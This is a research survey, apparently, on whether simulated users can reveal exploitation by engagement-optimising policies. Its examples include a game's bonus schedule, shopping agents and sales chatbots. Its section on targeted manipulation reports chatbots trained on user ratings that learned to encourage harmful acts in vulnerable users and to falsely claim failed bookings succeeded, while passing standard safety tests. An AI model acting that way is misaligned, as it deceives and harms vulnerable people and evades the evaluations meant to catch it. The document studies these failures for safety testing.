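One way to measure the uncertainty is to fit several user models, called an ensemble, and compare how much their predictions differ. Suppose bonuses of 500 coins hardly ever appear in the logs, and five models estimate the chance that a player carries on after one at 90%, 80%, 70%, 40% and 20%. The average is 60%, and the standard deviation is 26 points. For an ordinary bonus of 50 coins, all five estimates are about 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the penalty equals the standard deviation, the large bonus scores 34 and the ordinary one 48, so the policy chooses the ordinary one.

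Gao and colleagues found that this kind of caution leads recommenders to repeat popular items and neglect the rest. In logs from a video app and a music service, users who saw more repetition were generally less likely to return the next day, even among equally active users. The team therefore adjusted the penalty to favour variety. *DARLR* (2025) lets the penalty change during training. According to *ROLeR* (2024), penalties based on ensembles suffer from the same inaccurate predictions they are meant to guard against. Its method instead measures uncertainty by how far a user is from the most similar users in the data.

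None of these remedies adds a missing weakness to the user model. They change what a policy learns from simulated users, but a studio testing a finished policy is no longer training it. An ensemble can still give a useful warning, since strong disagreement between its models' predictions shows that the policy has taken the simulated players beyond the data. But matching predictions are weak evidence that the policy is safe. Five Rescorla-Wagner players with slightly different learning rates would all predict that a regular pattern of bonuses has no special appeal, because none of them can represent a pattern. An ensemble would need different kinds of user model to have much chance of revealing the problem.

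Pessimism can even weaken a test for exploitation, because it assumes the worst case for the studio, which is that players will stop. If a tester leaves the penalty in when scoring a policy, unfamiliar ways of keeping people playing will look less effective than they may really be. If a researcher trains a policy in simulation to see whether it will learn to exploit people, the penalty steers it away from unusual schedules before their effects can show up in the simulation. A safety test should instead assume the worst case for the player, which is that they keep playing. For example, one of the five models gives a 90% chance that a player carries on after the huge bonus. Even if a studio choosing a policy should probably discount that prediction as an error, a safety tester still needs to rule it out.

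### When the treatment changes the simulated person

With simulated players made from equations, a tester can at least hold the player fixed and change only the policy. For example, a player's learning rate can be set to 0.2 under both the neutral policy and the learned one. If a language model plays the person, the tester can't be sure the player stays fixed, because the prompt describes the person only in part and the model fills in the rest from context, which includes what the policy does.

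Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*. In their example, a language model plays a 30-year-old man talking to one of two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and the model may start to answer as a serious athlete would. The other coach keeps to general advice, and the model may answer as someone less active. If the simulated man likes the second coach better, the reason may be that the coach is better or that the man has become easier to please.

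In a real randomised trial, the treatment can't change who people were beforehand. Language models learn from text in which different people have different experiences, so an experience is also a clue to the kind of person who has it. For a simulated user with the stated traits $L$, the average response to treatment $a$ is

$$E[Y \mid a, L] = \sum_x E[Y \mid a, x, L]\; P(x \mid a, L),$$

where $x$ stands for all the traits that the prompt leaves out. In a randomised trial, the last factor would be $P(x \mid L)$, the same for both treatments. Because it depends on $a$ in the simulation, Lin and colleagues argue that a randomised experiment on such users works like an observational study, which compares people who were different to begin with.

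The error in a test of the bonus game could be large. Suppose casual players start another round 40% of the time under the neutral policy and 45% under the learned one, while heavy players start another 70% and 75% of the time, so the true effect is 5 percentage points for both groups. Suppose also that the prompt doesn't specify which kind of player to simulate, and the model plays a heavy player in 20% of runs under the neutral policy but 60% under the learned one, with its streaks and urgent offers. The simulated players then start another round 46% of the time under the neutral policy and 63% under the learned one, an apparent effect of 17 points. If the two shares of heavy players were swapped, the learned policy would seem to reduce play by 7 points.

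To detect drift, Lin and colleagues use negative controls, which are questions whose answers the treatment should not affect. After each treatment, they ask the simulated user about something like race or citizenship, then compare the answers between treatments by total variation distance. In the bonus game, a tester could ask how many hours a week the player spent on games last year. If 20% of the simulated players gave a heavy player's answer under one policy and 60% under the other, the distance would be 0.40, and the tester would know that the two groups were not the same people.

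Lin and colleagues tested six language models in two kinds of experiment, usually with 100 personas and 30 trials for each. In a survey, the simulated people read an argument for or against making border security a high priority, then gave their own view. In a conversation, an assistant praised or criticized a book or film, and the simulated user rated how likely they were to read or watch it. For most models, the answers to the control questions differed substantially between treatments. The main exceptions were the two smallest and oldest models, which barely drifted in the film experiment. The researchers suggest that stronger models drift more because they are better at working out who would be in a given conversation. But one of the two, Gemma-3-4B, drifted the most in the survey, so size can't be the whole explanation.

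They then tried to fix the drift by adding more facts to each persona and repeating the experiment. In the survey, adding general facts such as region, income, education and marital status at first made the drift worse for several models. Adding religion and facts closely related to the topic, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants, reduced it. The measured effects of the treatments also changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests drift had distorted the original results. The method didn't work for every model. In conversations, GPT-OSS-20B's drift hardly changed.

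Chance alone produces a difference between two small groups in this check. If two identical groups each give 30 answers to a yes-or-no question with even odds, the average distance between them is about 0.10. With five answers each, the number of trials for Gemini 3 Flash, it is about 0.25. A tester can estimate this background level by running the neutral policy twice and comparing the runs. Some control questions may also not be proper controls, since a statement about border security might change a real person's answer about the importance of fighting terrorism. And a model can give the same race and age every time while its unstated patience or self-control changes, so the most useful control questions for a test of exploitation would be about past habits with games and money.

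### Labels that depend on the old policy

Testers often want a particular kind of simulated user, such as one who is easily frustrated. They commonly have a language model read each logged conversation to the end and label the user, then train the simulator to produce that user's messages given the label. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Controllable User Simulation* that the simulated user then reflects the old policy, because the labels depend partly on how that policy behaved. For example, a user may have been labelled "easily frustrated" only because the assistant was unhelpful.

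They call the resulting error look-ahead bias, because the label contains information about how the conversation ended. In one example, a shop can recommend either of two items. Customers buy one item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the other 20% of the time. The old policy recommended each equally often, so half of the logged conversations are labeled "bought something". A simulator trained on these labels makes half of its customers buyers. If a new policy always recommends the better item, 80% of real customers buy it, but the simulator still shows 50% buying.

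The same mistake could hide exploitation. Suppose 10% of players under the old bonus policy sometimes played through the night, and the studio labelled them "binge players". A simulator that labels 10% of its players this way will show about 10% bingeing under any policy, including one that would make 30% of real players binge.

Using the label to stress-test a policy leads to the opposite problem. When Tennenholtz and colleagues told simulated shoppers that they would end up frustrated, 75% to 78% became frustrated with each of four shopping assistants, compared with 8% to 13% of real people. They then replaced the label with a starting mood and a rule for how it changes, such as losing patience quickly when misunderstood. With this change, 38.6% of the impatient shoppers became frustrated with a dry, long-winded assistant, compared with 9.8% with a sympathetic one. For the bonus game, this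 suggests describing a simulated player as someone who finds it hard to stop after a near miss, and letting whether they stay up all night depend on the policy.

The problem gets worse over a long conversation. In another example from Tennenholtz and colleagues, users make request A or B equally often. The old assistant succeeded with every A and half of the Bs, so two thirds of its successful conversations began with A. The new assistant succeeds with half of the As and a tenth of the Bs, so five sixths of its successful conversations begin with A. A simulator told to produce successful conversations still starts two thirds of them with A. They measure the mismatch by the ratio of the correct probability to the simulated one, which is 1.25 for A and 0.5 for B, with a variance of 0.125. They prove that if the variance is at least $\eta$ at every turn, the variance of the combined ratio after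 $T$ turns is at least $(1+\eta)^T - 1$. With $\eta$ = 0.125, this lower bound is about 2.2 after ten turns. The variance grows this way even if the simulator has learned the old conversations perfectly.

They propose several remedies. A simulator can use only traits the user had before the conversation, or it can generate the user's current state at each turn from the conversation so far. It can also receive a description of the assistant. To test the last two, they trained simulators on conversations between people and nine shoe-shopping assistants, then ran them with four assistants that were not in the training data. The table gives the variance in total words typed among simulated users, divided by the variance among real people, so 1 is a perfect match.

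| Simulator | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label from the whole conversation | 1.76 | 3.52 | 7.19 |
| The same label, plus a description of the assistant | 1.28 | 1.35 | 2.14 |
| State updated at each turn | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| State updated at each turn, plus a description of the assistant | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.07 |

The averages also improved. With a very terse assistant, real people typed 11.7 words per turn, the standard simulator produced 25.4, and the simulator with both remedies produced 11.8.

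These are large improvements, and they show that a simulator can cope with an unfamiliar policy when it resembles familiar ones. The four new assistants sold the same kind of product as the other nine and differed mainly in style. Word counts are also a poor guide to whether a simulated user would buy, refuse or leave. The mathematical guarantee for updating the user's state turn by turn assumes that people respond to the same history in the same way whichever policy produced it. Lucas doubted something close to this. The assumption seems reasonable for a short chat about shoes, but it could fail over a month of the bonus game. Players may read on a forum that the game now holds back bonuses from people on a losing streak, and their history of play would not record that.

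## Language models as simulated users: too cooperative, too careful, slow to leave

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) distinguishes communicative fidelity from decision fidelity. Communicative fidelity is how closely simulated users talk like real ones. Decision fidelity is how closely their decisions, including refusing and leaving, match those of real users in the same situation. For example, a simulated shopper can type about as many words as a real one but ask the price when the real one would have closed the window. Exploitation works through people's decisions, so a test for it depends mostly on decision fidelity.

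Most studies of language models as users provide little evidence about whether the models leave as readily as real users do, because they compare the models with people paid to play a part. A participant told to book a flight, for example, never decides not to fly. Chen instead compared a model with real customers, who were deciding whether to spend their own money.

### Customers who didn't buy

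The customers were parents using a Chinese matchmaking service to find partners for their adult children. A language model acting as a sales agent tried to persuade them to pay. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 led to a payment. Chen cut those off at the payment so that nothing said afterwards could reveal the outcome.

For the main test, Chen took 374 conversations, about half of them with parents who eventually paid, and stopped each one at up to three points. At each point, a language model, Claude, received the real conversation so far and a short profile of the parent, and wrote the parent's next message. Claude also judged the real and simulated messages, placing each on a five-stage scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding to buy (4). Both messages follow the same history and have the same judge, so if the judge tends to score a particular moment too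 high, both scores rise and the difference between them stays the same.

Let $D$ be the simulated score minus the real one. If a real parent replies "Busy" (0) and the simulated parent asks how much it costs (3), $D$ is 3. Chen averages $D$ within each conversation and then calculates the outcome-conditioned contrast,

$$\Delta = E[D \mid \text{did not buy}] - E[D \mid \text{bought}].$$

A positive contrast means the model exaggerates the interest of eventual non-buyers more than that of eventual buyers. The average error was +0.40 of a stage for non-buyers and +0.09 for buyers, so the contrast was about 0.30 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.46). The contrast was about the same with a simulator from another company, DeepSeek, and slightly larger with a DeepSeek judge.

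| Parents | Stage | Real messages | Simulated messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not buy | Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Did not buy | Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Did not buy | Deciding | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Bought | Resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Bought | Considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The simulated non-buyers think it over, whereas many real ones said no. Chen says the model reproduces buyers almost exactly, which overstates the match. The average error for buyers is small partly because opposite errors offset each other, as the model made buyers too keen in the first two thirds of the conversation (+0.20 and +0.28) and not keen enough near the end (−0.20).

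The error also depended on what the sales agent had just done. After a pitch, 45.3% of real parents and 75.2% of simulated ones were considering the offer. After a push to close the sale, 18.9% of real parents and 10.7% of simulated ones resisted. After a neutral question, the shares considering the offer were nearly the same, at 3.5% of real parents and 4.7% of simulated ones. These figures combine buyers and non-buyers. Training a sales agent on these simulated parents would teach it to pitch more than it should.

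### Permission to say no

Chen tried to make the simulated parents less eager with a prompt that allowed them to be bored or impatient, change the subject or not answer. The average error over all parents fell from +0.24 to −0.04. But the contrast fell only from 0.304 to 0.285, because the simulated buyers had become too reluctant (−0.19) while the non-buyers were still slightly too keen (+0.10). Chen concludes that the model had learned to act uninterested without learning which parents should, and warns that a simulator can match the average user and still be wrong about both groups.

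The warning about averages is sound, but the contrast is hard to interpret because even a perfect simulator would not score zero. Suppose 100 parents have had the same conversation so far, and 50 of them will eventually pay. In their next message, 10% of the future buyers and 30% of the future non-buyers resist. A simulator that is given only the conversation can do no better than resist 20% of the time. It will resist too little for the non-buyers and too much for the buyers, which produces a positive contrast. Chen argues that the model lacks a way of behaving, not information, since it is given the same conversation as the parent, but only the parent knows how willing they are to pay.

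The errors that remained after the instruction fit this explanation. The simulator was roughly right on average, but a little too keen when simulating non-buyers and too reluctant when simulating buyers. With non-buyers and buyers in the service's real proportions, about five to two, the average error would have been only +0.02. The instructed simulator may therefore be close to the best possible with the same information.

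Missing information can't explain why the simulator without the instruction was too keen overall or responded so strongly to pitches, because both results are averages over buyers and non-buyers. They are therefore better evidence of over-cooperation than the contrast is. Chen broke the results down by sales tactic only for the simulator without the instruction, so we don't know whether the instruction also corrects the response to a pitch.

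If simulated users lack private willingness, a tester could try supplying it. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that none of the models it tested could reproduce participants' initial stances, and that without the real stances, the simulated changes of mind differed significantly from people's. When given the real stances, some of the models no longer differed significantly. In the bonus game, a tester could similarly tell each simulated player how long a matching real player had meant to play, but the studio would first have to ask the real players.

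Chen's evidence comes from one service in one language, and parents negotiating for their children may refuse more indirectly than other customers. No people checked the judge's labels. Chen tested only single messages, so the study doesn't show whether the errors accumulate or cancel out over a whole simulated conversation. Despite the paper's title, the study did not measure walking away, because every simulated message needed a real one for comparison and a parent who had gone silent could not appear in the results.

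### Guessing when people leave

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether language models can predict when users leave. It used 735 real conversations between people and a chatbot, each of which ended after eight turns. After every turn, a language model predicted whether the user would stop there. GPT 5.4 predicted a departure in 26.0% of all conversations and picked the right turn in 3.9%. Gemini 3 Flash predicted a departure in 59.4% and picked the right turn in 10.7%. Choosing one of the eight turns at random would have been right 12.5% of the time.

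The researchers then tried to make a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, behave more like a user. They had it describe the same conversations once from the user's side and once from the assistant's, and measured the difference in its internal activity. Adding that difference to the model's activity while it made predictions raised the share of predicted departures from 48.4% to as much as 66.8%. But its accuracy about the exact turn never rose above 5.9%, and at the strongest setting it predicted that about 15% of users would leave after the first turn. Like Chen's instruction, the change affected how often simulated users left more than whether they left at the right time.

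Some departures are probably impossible to predict from the text, since people also stop for reasons unrelated to the conversation, such as dinner. Still, the study supports the common explanation that these models over-cooperate because developers train them to be helpful assistants and the training persists when they play someone else. The internal difference between user and assistant pointed away from traits such as "cooperative" and "accommodating", though only modestly.

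### Easier customers

Simulated users that cooperate too much can make the system under test look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 451 people with 31 language models as customers, using the same 165 airline and shopping requests and the same customer service agent. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the requests when people made them and up to 77.8% when language models did.

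The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. They gave complete details at the start, while people gave them in pieces, and they complained less when something went wrong. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. The study combines measures like these with users' ratings and the agent's success rate into an index from 0 to 100. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

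A better prompt wasn't an easy fix either. When the researchers gave GPT-5 mini a persona based on their own findings, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or speak more like people than it did with real people, apparently because those models followed the task poorly. Apart from OpenAI's GPT models, stronger models were not reliably better at playing users.

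Simulated ratings tend to be too positive, though not on every measure. GPT-5.1 overestimated people's willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points on a scale with only a few steps, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had finished the task.

The people in this study were playing a part, so it shows less about willingness than Chen's does. The same applies to Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, who gave people in four countries 18 shopping requests from the same benchmark. The researchers had chosen the requests to span six levels of difficulty, from those on which the agent always failed with simulated customers to those on which it always succeeded. They then measured the average gap between simulated and human success at each level,

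$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|,$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at level $i$ and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations. This is known as expected calibration error.

By design, simulated customers' success rate averaged 50% over the six levels. The average for participants in the United States was close, at 45.2%, but the calibration error was 15.1 points because people did better than simulated customers at some levels and worse at others. On the hardest requests, where simulated customers had always failed, people succeeded 30.8% of the time. At the level where simulated customers had succeeded 60% of the time, people succeeded 39.0% of the time.

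Part of the gap on the hardest requests may come from how the researchers chose them. They ran each request only five times with simulated customers, so a request that failed all five times may have failed by chance. Chance wouldn't explain much of the 21-point gap at the 60% level. The agent's success rate on the benchmark's full set of shopping requests also varied by up to nine points when the researchers changed only the model that played the customer.

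Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to see who was at fault. The customer alone was at fault in 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. The simulated customers followed their instructions more exactly. A policy can exploit confusion, for example by offering a bonus with conditions that are easy to misread, but a simulated player who reads every condition correctly will not be misled.

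### Too careful, and too well informed

A simulated user that is cooperative in conversation may still be hard to fool. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated 15 published studies of people's attitudes and behaviour, with 12 language models as the participants. The models' average scores for agreement with the original findings ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100, and larger models often did worse. The simulated people often applied security rules too broadly or behaved in an idealised way.

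Of 759 simulated people with personas written for the questionnaire, 754 gave the most careful answer possible when asked how often they shredded or burned personal documents. With personas that described their attitude to privacy more generally, the answers varied more, and 125 simulated people mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder.

In the original experiment, people revealed more sensitive information when they had explicit control over which of their answers would be published, an effect the researchers call the control paradox. Some of the simulated groups revealed less when they had that control. This is the most relevant result for exploitation because a game that lets players choose their own bonus schedule might get them to play longer through a similar feeling of control, and these simulated players could make it look harmless.

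Some simulated people, however, shared anything online without a thought, and a prompt that asked them to weigh convenience against risk made their behaviour somewhat more realistic. The behaviour scores also need careful interpretation. They reward a large effect in the right direction even when the effect in real people was smaller, so a simulator that greatly exaggerates a weakness can outscore one that reproduces it accurately.

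Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, looked at when people accept an AI's answer. In the original study, 50 people saw a question and the beginning of an answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to use the answer or look it up. The questions covered five subjects, and the wording was confident, moderately sure or unsure, which gave 15 combinations. Even the most accurate simulated user was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Most of the models accepted confident answers far too rarely, whereas Phi 3.5 accepted unsure ones far too often. Averaging Wang and Hu's figures over the five subjects gives these acceptance rates:

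| Who decided | Confident wording | Unsure wording | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.7% | 9.4% | 77 |
| Mistral Small | 42.9% | 11.1% | 32 |
| Phi 3.5 | 93.4% | 77.0% | 16 |

All seven models that Wang and Hu tested respond much less than people do to how confident the AI sounds. This holds even though Mistral Small shows too little trust in the AI overall and Phi 3.5 shows too much. A test that used any of the seven to compare a confident sales pitch with a hesitant one would therefore understate the effect of confidence. The study covered only downloadable models with up to 72 billion parameters, so stronger commercial models may do better.

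Stronger models have a related problem, however. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied real conversations in which a chatbot either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna wrote the user's reply instead, it pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. (It also often claimed that the chatbot had misunderstood it. About half of those replies were really a way of insisting, and counting them as pushback would shrink the difference between Luna and real users without removing it.)

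Luna seemed to respond mainly to whether the chatbot was right. Another language model judged the chatbot's position in each conversation, with these results:

| What the chatbot did | Its position | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user | Judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user | Judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user's view | Judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
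| Endorsed the user's view | Judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In the last row, the simulated user argues against its own opinion. In one conversation, a user claimed that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user then repeated the claim, but Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

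A player in the bonus game might tell the game's chatbot that after six losses a win must be due, and a chatbot built to keep people playing might agree. Most real players would be pleased to hear this, but a simulated player like Luna would probably point out that the rounds are independent. In the test, agreeing with a player's mistaken belief would then look ineffective.

Huang's results differ between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished between the chatbot's challenges and endorsements about as much as people did, but they pushed back too often overall, up to 50% of the time after a challenge. Giving Luna examples of real replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's but did not make its replies depend more on what the chatbot had done. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the chatbot agreed, cut the rate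 at which it objected to mistaken endorsements from 56.6% to 41.3%, still far above the rate for people. The correctness ratings are uncertain, since a second language model agreed with them only moderately.

### Which way the error points

None of these studies tested a policy for exploitation, so the effect of these errors on such a test has to be inferred. Over-cooperation would probably cause false alarms about pressure tactics. If three quarters of simulated customers consider an offer after a pitch, when fewer than half of real ones do, pitching looks more powerful than it is. A test that counted decisions to buy instead might not raise a false alarm, because Chen's simulated non-buyers were no more likely to reach the point of buying.

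Caution and knowledge bias the test in the opposite direction. A simulated user who distrusts confident advice, reads the conditions and corrects its own mistakes lacks the weaknesses that a policy would exploit, so the test gives false reassurance. Favourable ratings from simulated users add to it if the tester relies on asking them how they feel.

Simulated users who don't leave when real ones would can cause either error. Suppose a shop's chatbot makes repeated offers, and one in ten leads to a purchase the customer regrets. If half of the remaining customers leave after each offer, a real customer sees two offers on average and makes 0.2 regretted purchases. A simulated customer who stays for 20 offers makes 2 on average, so the test exaggerates the harm tenfold because it omits the protection real customers get by leaving.

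Now suppose the policy works by stopping people from leaving. In the bonus game, a real player has a one-in-five chance of deciding to quit after each round, and so plays 5 rounds on average. The learned policy offers a bonus at that moment, and the player stays half the time, which raises the average to 10 rounds. A simulated player who never tries to quit plays until the test ends under both policies, so the test shows no effect.

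Making simulated players quit more often would not be enough to fix this, because the policy has to detect that a player is about to leave from signs such as a run of losses. If simulated players quit at moments unrelated to those signs, as the evidence on timing suggests they might, the policy will offer bonuses at the wrong times and look weaker than it is. Rewriting the prompt to make players quit may also change what kind of person the model plays, a problem called user drift.

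The error may be smaller for tricks in the design of a page. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) added manipulative features to 55 real websites and compared 29 people with five AI agents that use a computer. Both the people and the agents avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but usually resisted more obvious tricks, such as messages that shame the user for declining. However, these agents were carrying out a person's instructions, not imitating a person.

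Similar failure rates can also have different causes. Tang and Chen (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found that people gave in to such tricks through mental shortcuts and habit, while agents had gaps in how they carried out a task and sometimes put finishing it ahead of protecting the user even when they had noticed the trick. A warning label might therefore help people and do nothing for agents. Language models are also unreliable at predicting ordinary clicks. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, compared GPT's first clicks on a page with those of 3,431 people, and the two differed significantly in 53% of tasks. (Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells user testing with real people, and the third is also affiliated with it.)

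Simulated users could overestimate or underestimate how much hidden persuasion changes people's beliefs. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice. For some of them, the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as making them more dependent on it. The researchers measured people's beliefs before and after, then asked language models to predict the change. The predictions correlated with the real changes at only about 0.3 to 0.5, and some models consistently predicted too much change while others predicted too little. Scores from tools that detect manipulative language were unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved.

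The table lists the likely error for each way a policy might influence people. The middle column comes from the studies except where marked, and every entry in the last column is an inference.

| Route of influence | How simulated users differ from people | Likely error in a test for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated pitches and pressure | They refuse less and consider the offer more | False alarm, if the test counts interest |
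| Agreeing with a mistaken belief | GPT-6 Luna objects far more often | False reassurance |
| Confident advice | Confident wording affects them less, at least in smaller models | False reassurance |
| A feeling of safety or control | They are often too careful, though not always | False reassurance |
| Confusing conditions | They follow instructions more exactly | False reassurance |
| Tricks in page design | Agents acting for people fall for many of the same tricks; simulated users may differ (inference) | Possibly small, direction unknown |
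| Hidden persuasion | Some models overestimate changes of belief and others underestimate them | Either |
| Pestering that drives people away | They stay too long (partly inference) | False alarm |
| Offers to people about to leave | They seldom try to leave, or do so at the wrong time (partly inference) | False reassurance |

One policy can use several of these routes at once. An offer that expires in ten minutes and appears just as a player is about to quit uses both pressure and timing. The simulated player would probably respond too strongly to the pressure and too weakly to the timing, and nobody can say in advance which error would be larger. A tester could separate the two by showing the same offer at random moments, and then an offer without a deadline to players who are about to quit.

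The errors also affect which tactics a policy learns from simulated users. It will learn that pressure works, because the simulated users keep listening. It has little chance to learn how to keep people who are trying to leave, because simulated users rarely try. A researcher who trains a policy this way to see whether a reward for engagement leads to exploitation could therefore warn about aggressive sales talk but miss the use of a bonus timed to stop someone from leaving.

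## Policies that treat users differently: rare vulnerable people and recognisable test users

The puzzle game's bonus policy takes each player's record as input, so it can treat someone who buys coins after every losing streak differently from someone who has never bought any. If it exploits only a few of the players who buy after losing, the results for everyone else will look normal, and a test that averages over all players may miss the exploitation.

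### Chatbots trained for a thumbs up

The founding demonstration is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already had safety training. This chatbot answered simulated users played by another language model, which also rated the answers. The researchers then trained the chatbot towards the best-rated answers and away from the worst-rated ones, and repeated the cycle. The training rewarded answers that satisfied the simulated users, even if the advice was bad.

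The conversations lasted one or two turns and covered four kinds of setting:

| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Help with a booking | Apparent success, when the booking tool had in fact failed | Claim that the booking went through, or talk the user out of it |
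| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after going ahead | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

In these experiments every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is least realistic for the therapy setting, where many people would value an honest answer. The researchers therefore repeated that setting with a mixed population. A language model wrote each user's background, with instructions to give vulnerable users a trait suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others a trait suggesting independence. Only the vulnerable users rated harmful encouragement highly. Even when they made up 2% of the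 population, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. The result also held when the backgrounds did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible, so the exact cue didn't matter much.

Training leads to targeting vulnerable users because that gets the highest average rating. Suppose a good rating counts as +1 and a bad one as −1. Honest advice to everyone averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and encouraging everyone averages −0.96. Encouraging only the vulnerable users and advising the rest honestly averages 1, the maximum. Targeting adds only 0.04 to the overall average, but it raises the rating by 2 points in a conversation with a vulnerable user. The chatbot can learn to handle those conversations differently without anyone programming it to or knowing that the vulnerable users exist.

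### Safety tests that missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbots through standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The scores often didn't change, even for chatbots trained on users who all rewarded harm. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model. This makes sense if signs of dependence trigger the harmful behaviour, because the test questions don't contain them.

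Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data as a remedy, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the test scores, which made the tests more misleading. Another remedy, using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, often helped. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to nudge people away from booking at all, which is harder to notice.

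Having a language model read the chatbot's answers worked better as a test. It recognised open encouragement of harm in the therapy and political settings, though it could miss the subtler behaviour in the other two. But it needs conversations like those used in training, which an outside auditor usually can't get. Scripted accounts in the bonus game would likewise miss the harmful offers if none had the history that triggers them.

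### Would real users teach a chatbot this?

Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated ratings don't represent real users in every setting. They argue that the ratings need only be plausible for a small minority, since that is enough to teach the behaviour. Some people reward answers that confirm their biases, and some rate an answer before its harm has appeared. In the booking setting, users can't see that the tool has failed. A few people may reward harmful answers on purpose.

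This is a good defence of the ratings, but the result also depends on the cues. A language model wrote each background around a trait that matched the user's ratings, so the chatbot had a reliable cue to learn from. Real cues are less reliable, which matters a great deal when vulnerable people are rare. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and 90% of them sound dependent on the chatbot, as do 5% of the other users. Only 27% of the users who sound dependent are then vulnerable, so encouraging all of them would lower the average rating, and training would discourage it. If only 1% of the other users sound dependent, the share rises to 65%, and encouraging everyone who sounds dependent would raise the average rating.

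A game that trains for revenue can use a much less reliable cue, because its mistakes lose it less. Suppose an urgent offer earns an extra 10 from a vulnerable player and loses 0.1 in goodwill with anyone else. The offer is profitable whenever more than about 1% of the players who receive it are vulnerable. If 2% of all players are vulnerable, the policy gains by sending the offer to everybody, and gains more if it has even a weak clue about whom to leave out.

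Evidence from real feedback is more limited. Williams and colleagues did not train on real users, which would have been costly and ethically doubtful. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people rating them, in settings where less was at stake. An opinion post, *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, attributes the sycophancy of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the post is right about the cause, real ratings can produce the broad version of the effect, but the post gives no evidence of targeting. The flattery became so excessive that OpenAI had to withdraw one update. The same change would have been much easier to overlook if it had been confined to one user in fifty.

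### How many simulated players are enough?

If a share $p$ of the simulated players that a user model produces are vulnerable, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^n.$$

If 2% of players are vulnerable ($p = 0.02$), a test with 100 simulated players has a 13% chance of including no vulnerable players. A 95% chance of including at least one requires 149 players.

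A test can include vulnerable players and still miss the harm. Suppose the learned policy gets the 2% of players who are vulnerable to play ten extra hours a week and doesn't affect anyone else. Average weekly play rises by only 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, and the median doesn't change. If weekly play normally varies between players with a standard deviation of 5 hours, an A/B test would need about 10,000 players in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that rise. A test of vulnerable players alone would need only about six in each group, but the tester would have to know who they were.

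Simulation has a real advantage here, because each simulated player can go through both policies. The tester can list the players whose behaviour changed most, and someone with ten extra hours appears at the top of the list however little the average moved. A tester can also make half the simulated players vulnerable and then give them a weight of 2% when calculating averages. (That is safe for a finished policy. If the policy is still learning from the simulated players, changing their proportions changes what it learns.)

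Searching for the kind of simulated player that the bonus policy affects most can work better than sampling players at random. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes AI agents that look for misbehaviour by altering a task, watching how a model responds and adjusting the next attempt. A studio could search for these players in the same way.

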